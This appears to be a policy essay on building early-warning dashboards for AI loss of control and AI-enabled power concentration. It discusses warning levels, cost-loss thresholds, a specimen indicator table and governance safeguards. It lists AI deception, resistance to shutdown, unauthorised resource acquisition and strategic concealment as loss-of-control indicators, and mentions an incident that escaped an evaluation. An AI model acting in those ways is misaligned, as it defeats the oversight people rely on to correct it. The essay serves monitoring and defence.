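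The phases give donors a common language but do not oblige them to send aid. Forecasters warned of a crisis in Somalia from late 2010, yet large-scale aid came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 260,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration. A phase that requires mass deaths is a lagging indicator, so the useful triggers are lower on the scale. Governments can also suspend their participation, as Sudan's did in December 2024, just before a report that famine had spread.

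Intelligence agencies use a different method, called indications and warning. They list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as calling up reservists, and then look for evidence of it. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI systems that their operators can no longer restrain. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would signal danger, from indications, which are documented cases of them. The seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The warning levels are:

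- Level 0: no signs
- Level 1: signs only in research or controlled tests
- Level 2: isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings of the same behaviour
- Level 3: a consistent pattern across different uses
- Level 4: widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm
- Level 5: control has failed and corrections do not work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be hard to assign to one level, because it began in an evaluation (Level 1) but did harm outside it (Level 4). Separate scales for where an incident happened and how much harm it did would avoid this problem.

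Analysts can also see the right signs and explain them away. In autumn 1973 Israeli military intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather, but its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack without better aircraft and missiles, and rated war unlikely until the morning it began. Israel had raised its alert that spring at considerable expense, and no attack had followed.

For power concentration, the list of indicators would have to cover people and institutions as well as model behaviour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) offers some candidates. It compares AI systems in democracies and autocracies and finds the same enabling features in both, including overreliance on automation, centralised data, gaps in oversight, and the use of administrative and military infrastructure for control. These features do not depend on advanced or even accurate AI, so monitoring that began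 only once models were more capable would start too late.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to choose which signs to watch. Experts together draw a causal graph, with arrows from each development to those it makes more likely, and look in it for early warning signs, or "canaries". A development is a better canary if it leads to several dangers rather than one. For example, central control over software updates could let one operator command a whole fleet of police drones, and could also let somebody change how a benefits system treats the government's critics.

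The experts judge what causes what, but somebody else must decide how to respond to a warning sign. Understanding the causes does not ensure that anyone acts. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets knew that cold could make the rubber seals fail, and advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

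### Combining five indicators

Readers of a dashboard will want a single number. Suppose a dashboard scores five checks on power from 0 (gone) to 100 (intact) and treats a score below 50 as a warning.

| Check | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of AI suppliers | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| Outsiders' access to the best models | 60 | 85 | 45 |
| Approvals needed to search state data | 60 | 90 | 85 |
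| People needed to clear a protest | 60 | 5 | 85 |
| Oversight by parliament | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 77 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 5 | 45 |

Two loyal operators can clear a square in Country B, but its average score is ten points higher than Country A's. Even though V-Dem's electoral formula penalises very low scores, it would still put B ahead, at 0.36 to 0.34, if all five checks had equal weights.

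An alarm based on the lowest score catches Country B, but it also goes off in Country C, where a developer is holding back one model for security reasons. If each score had an independent 10 per cent chance a year of falling below 50 for a harmless reason, this alarm would go off in 41 per cent of years without a takeover. Requiring two low scores would cut this to 8 per cent. If a real takeover had an independent 60 per cent chance of pushing each score below 50, the stricter rule would still catch 91 per cent of takeovers, compared with 99 per cent for the original alarm.

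A rule that requires two low scores would miss Country B. A better rule would trigger an alert if any score fell below 20 or if two fell below 50, which would flag only Country B. The calculations also assume that the scores are independent, but two scores that rely on the same experts may both fall because of the same mistake. *The AI Power Disparity Index* warns that different dimensions of power may not be comparable. The dashboard should therefore show every score separately and use the combined rule only to decide when someone must review them.

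### How likely must the danger be?

Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, which has probability p, acting prevents a loss of L. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C, which means p > C / L

If acting costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If a takeover would cause a loss of 100 and the action stops one takeover in five, L is 20.

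The Institute for Security and Technology uses the same figure, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The downside of making something a priority is small compared with a catastrophe, so the threshold under this formula could be much lower. The threshold is higher for drastic measures, as three possible responses to a suspicious government AI system show.

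| Step | Cost | Avoidable loss | Threshold on its own | Threshold for going beyond the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the access records | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% | |
| Suspend the system for a month | 1 | 20 | 5% | 6.6% |
| Take over the company that supplies it | 30 | 60 | 50% | 73% |

The last column divides the extra cost by the extra loss prevented, which for the takeover is (30 − 1) / (60 − 20). A drastic step prevents less additional loss once a milder one has removed part of the danger. Officials can also switch a suspended system back on after a false alarm, but they may never return a nationalised company to its owners.

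The coup alarm in the earlier example had a precision of 14 per cent, so about six in seven suspensions based on it would be unnecessary. That precision would still be high enough to justify a suspension, but far too low to justify a takeover. Even without an alarm, the risk was about 0.5 per cent, which is enough to justify demanding access records. Those records should therefore go to an outside body routinely.

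Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-enabled takeover precisely, but some decisions do not require a precise estimate. If forecasters put the probability between 1 and 10 per cent, then anywhere in that range it is right to demand records and wrong to respond with a takeover. Only the decision about the suspension requires a better estimate.

Officials can avoid estimating a probability in the middle of a crisis if they agree beforehand which events would push it over the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, recommends concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found its Claude models fully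 autonomous in none of the research tasks it examined, although about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any moment. Anthropic could be far from the trigger or close to it depending on what "substantially" means, so officials have to define the term before they measure automation.

Thresholds also depend on the policy goal. In Nayebi's model of AI-funded payments to the public, AI productivity must reach about 5.6 times today's level to fund payments worth 11 per cent of the economy, and 3.3 times to fund payments worth 5 per cent. He presents the result as a diagnostic tool, not a rule for deciding policy mechanically.

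### A specimen dashboard

The thresholds below are untested, illustrative figures for an imaginary democracy. Most trigger a question, a hearing or a short suspension, because these responses are worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. The responsible body is never the one whose conduct the indicator measures.

| Indicator | Source | Update | Threshold | Responsible body | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
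| Fewest people who can carry out a police or military operation at home | Access records and exercises | Before each software update | Fewer than 10, or half of last year's number | Parliament's security committee | Block the update until it has held a hearing |
| Searches of linked government records without outside approval | Access logs | Monthly | Any search covering more than 1,000 people | Data-protection authority | Suspend such searches for 30 days |
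| Court orders and parliamentary summonses that the government ignores | Court and parliamentary records | Weekly | One, for 14 days | Ombudsman | Ask the constitutional court to enforce it |
| Months without service if a critical AI supplier withdraws | Replacement drills | Yearly | More than one | Parliament's budget committee | Withhold money for renewal until a second model is certified |
| Time a model stays restricted to insiders and chosen partners | Developers' reports and embedded evaluators | Monthly | Six months | AI regulator | Require a list of users and reasons |
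| HHI for ownership of AI compute | Epoch AI's estimates and electricity records | Quarterly | A rise of 100 points in a year, to above 1,800 | Competition authority | Open an inquiry |
| Share of government revenue from citizens | Treasury accounts | Yearly | A fall of 5 points in three years | Independent fiscal council | Report to parliament on who controls the new revenue |
| Overdue data for any indicator above | Publication log | Weekly | 30 days late with no published reason | The dashboard's publisher | Issue a warning and ask the responsible body to obtain the data |

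Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos model on 24 February 2026, so the six-month threshold for restricted models would have passed on 24 August, while Mythos's full hacking abilities were still closed to the public. A regulator would then have asked who was using them and why. Anthropic had already described its partners and its reasons, so answering would have taken little effort and might have revealed more about use by its own staff. The regulator could not start counting the six months for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has published no start date, and the missing date would itself trigger a warning.

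The compute threshold requires both a high level and a rise. Chip manufacturing has been far above 1,800 points for years, so a threshold based on level alone would always be met, and officials would soon ignore it. But a dangerous, stable monopoly would never trigger an inquiry, so the competition authority would also need to review such markets at fixed intervals.

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI improves quickly, and recommend following several imperfect indicators in real time. The revenue share and the supplier drills would not provide real-time data, but they track dependence, which changes slowly.

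### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies already tie thresholds to actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, the highest being Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and it kept the model's full cyber capabilities restricted at release.

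OpenAI had fixed the threshold in advance and acted on a possibility instead of waiting for proof, which is consistent with the cost-loss formula. But the company itself wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and chose the response. The response also widened the gap between what insiders and outsiders could use, so an action that reduces the danger of misuse can set off an alarm about exclusive access, and both alarms can be right. If a regulator could see the list of authorised users, the company could keep the restriction while the regulator checked for favouritism. OpenAI's cyber threshold also depends only on what a model can do, so one executive could take sole control of a model without crossing it.

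A company can abandon a threshold it has set, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Staff began using the early Mythos model the same day, but the timing does not show that one caused the other.

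The change follows from the formula. Suppose a company loses 5 by pausing and the pause prevents a loss of 20, so the threshold is 25 per cent. If competitors draw level and would build the same model anyway, the pause might prevent a loss of only 4. The threshold becomes 125 per cent, which no probability can reach. Anthropic therefore had a serious argument for the change, but the same argument means a lone company's pledge is weakest when competition is most intense. A pause prevents more loss if the pledge binds all the leading developers, because nobody else builds the model in the meantime. Companies could also promise several months' notice before weakening a threshold, which would give a legislature time to put the original threshold into law.

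### Who should run it

*The AI Power Disparity Index* suggests a group of experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, ideally working within an established project such as Stanford's AI Index. *AI observatories as democratic infrastructure*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes independent observatories modelled on those that track disease, typically involving researchers, policymakers, civil society organisations and the people affected. Companies and ministries would bring knowledge that others lack, but they are also among those being monitored, and with a vote they could delay a bad score or argue for a softer threshold.

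Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping forecasters independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and spreading the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. For a dashboard, universities in several countries could collect the data and publish the scores. Companies and ministries could comment publicly but not vote, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could check the secret figures. The law would then give each responsible body a fixed time to act or explain publicly why it had not. The power to suspend a system would rest with bodies that have no say over the scores, not with the universities.

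International sharing would matter most to smaller countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI, as quoted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #194*, warns that most countries depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Funding is also a problem. Longview Philanthropy expected initial grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. Such a grant could pay for building a dashboard, but not for collecting the decades of data needed to show long-term trends.

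### When an alarm becomes a pretext

A leader can use a real or invented danger to escape checks on their power. In June 1975, an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. Within two weeks, her government declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance", and then jailed opponents and censored the press. A future government could cite a dashboard's warnings to justify seizing the country's leading AI developer, claiming to protect the public from concentrated power. Whoever ordered the seizure would then control the developer's models, chips and staff.

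Longview Philanthropy similarly warns that sudden shifts could lead countries to nationalise AI development and so concentrate power further. It adds that governments could misuse tools for detecting secret loyalties, such as registries of model weights and logs of training data, to control how companies train their models.

For this reason, none of the actions in the specimen dashboard gives the executive a new power. Alarms about companies go to regulators and the competition authority, and alarms about the government go to parliament, the ombudsman and the courts. The arrangement fails if the executive controls those bodies, so their heads need protection from dismissal before the dashboard is in use.

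Some emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model, may still require stronger measures. To limit these measures, a law on AI emergencies could copy the rule in South Africa's constitution that a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent of the members. The law could also require the government to hand over access logs and staffing figures daily during the emergency.
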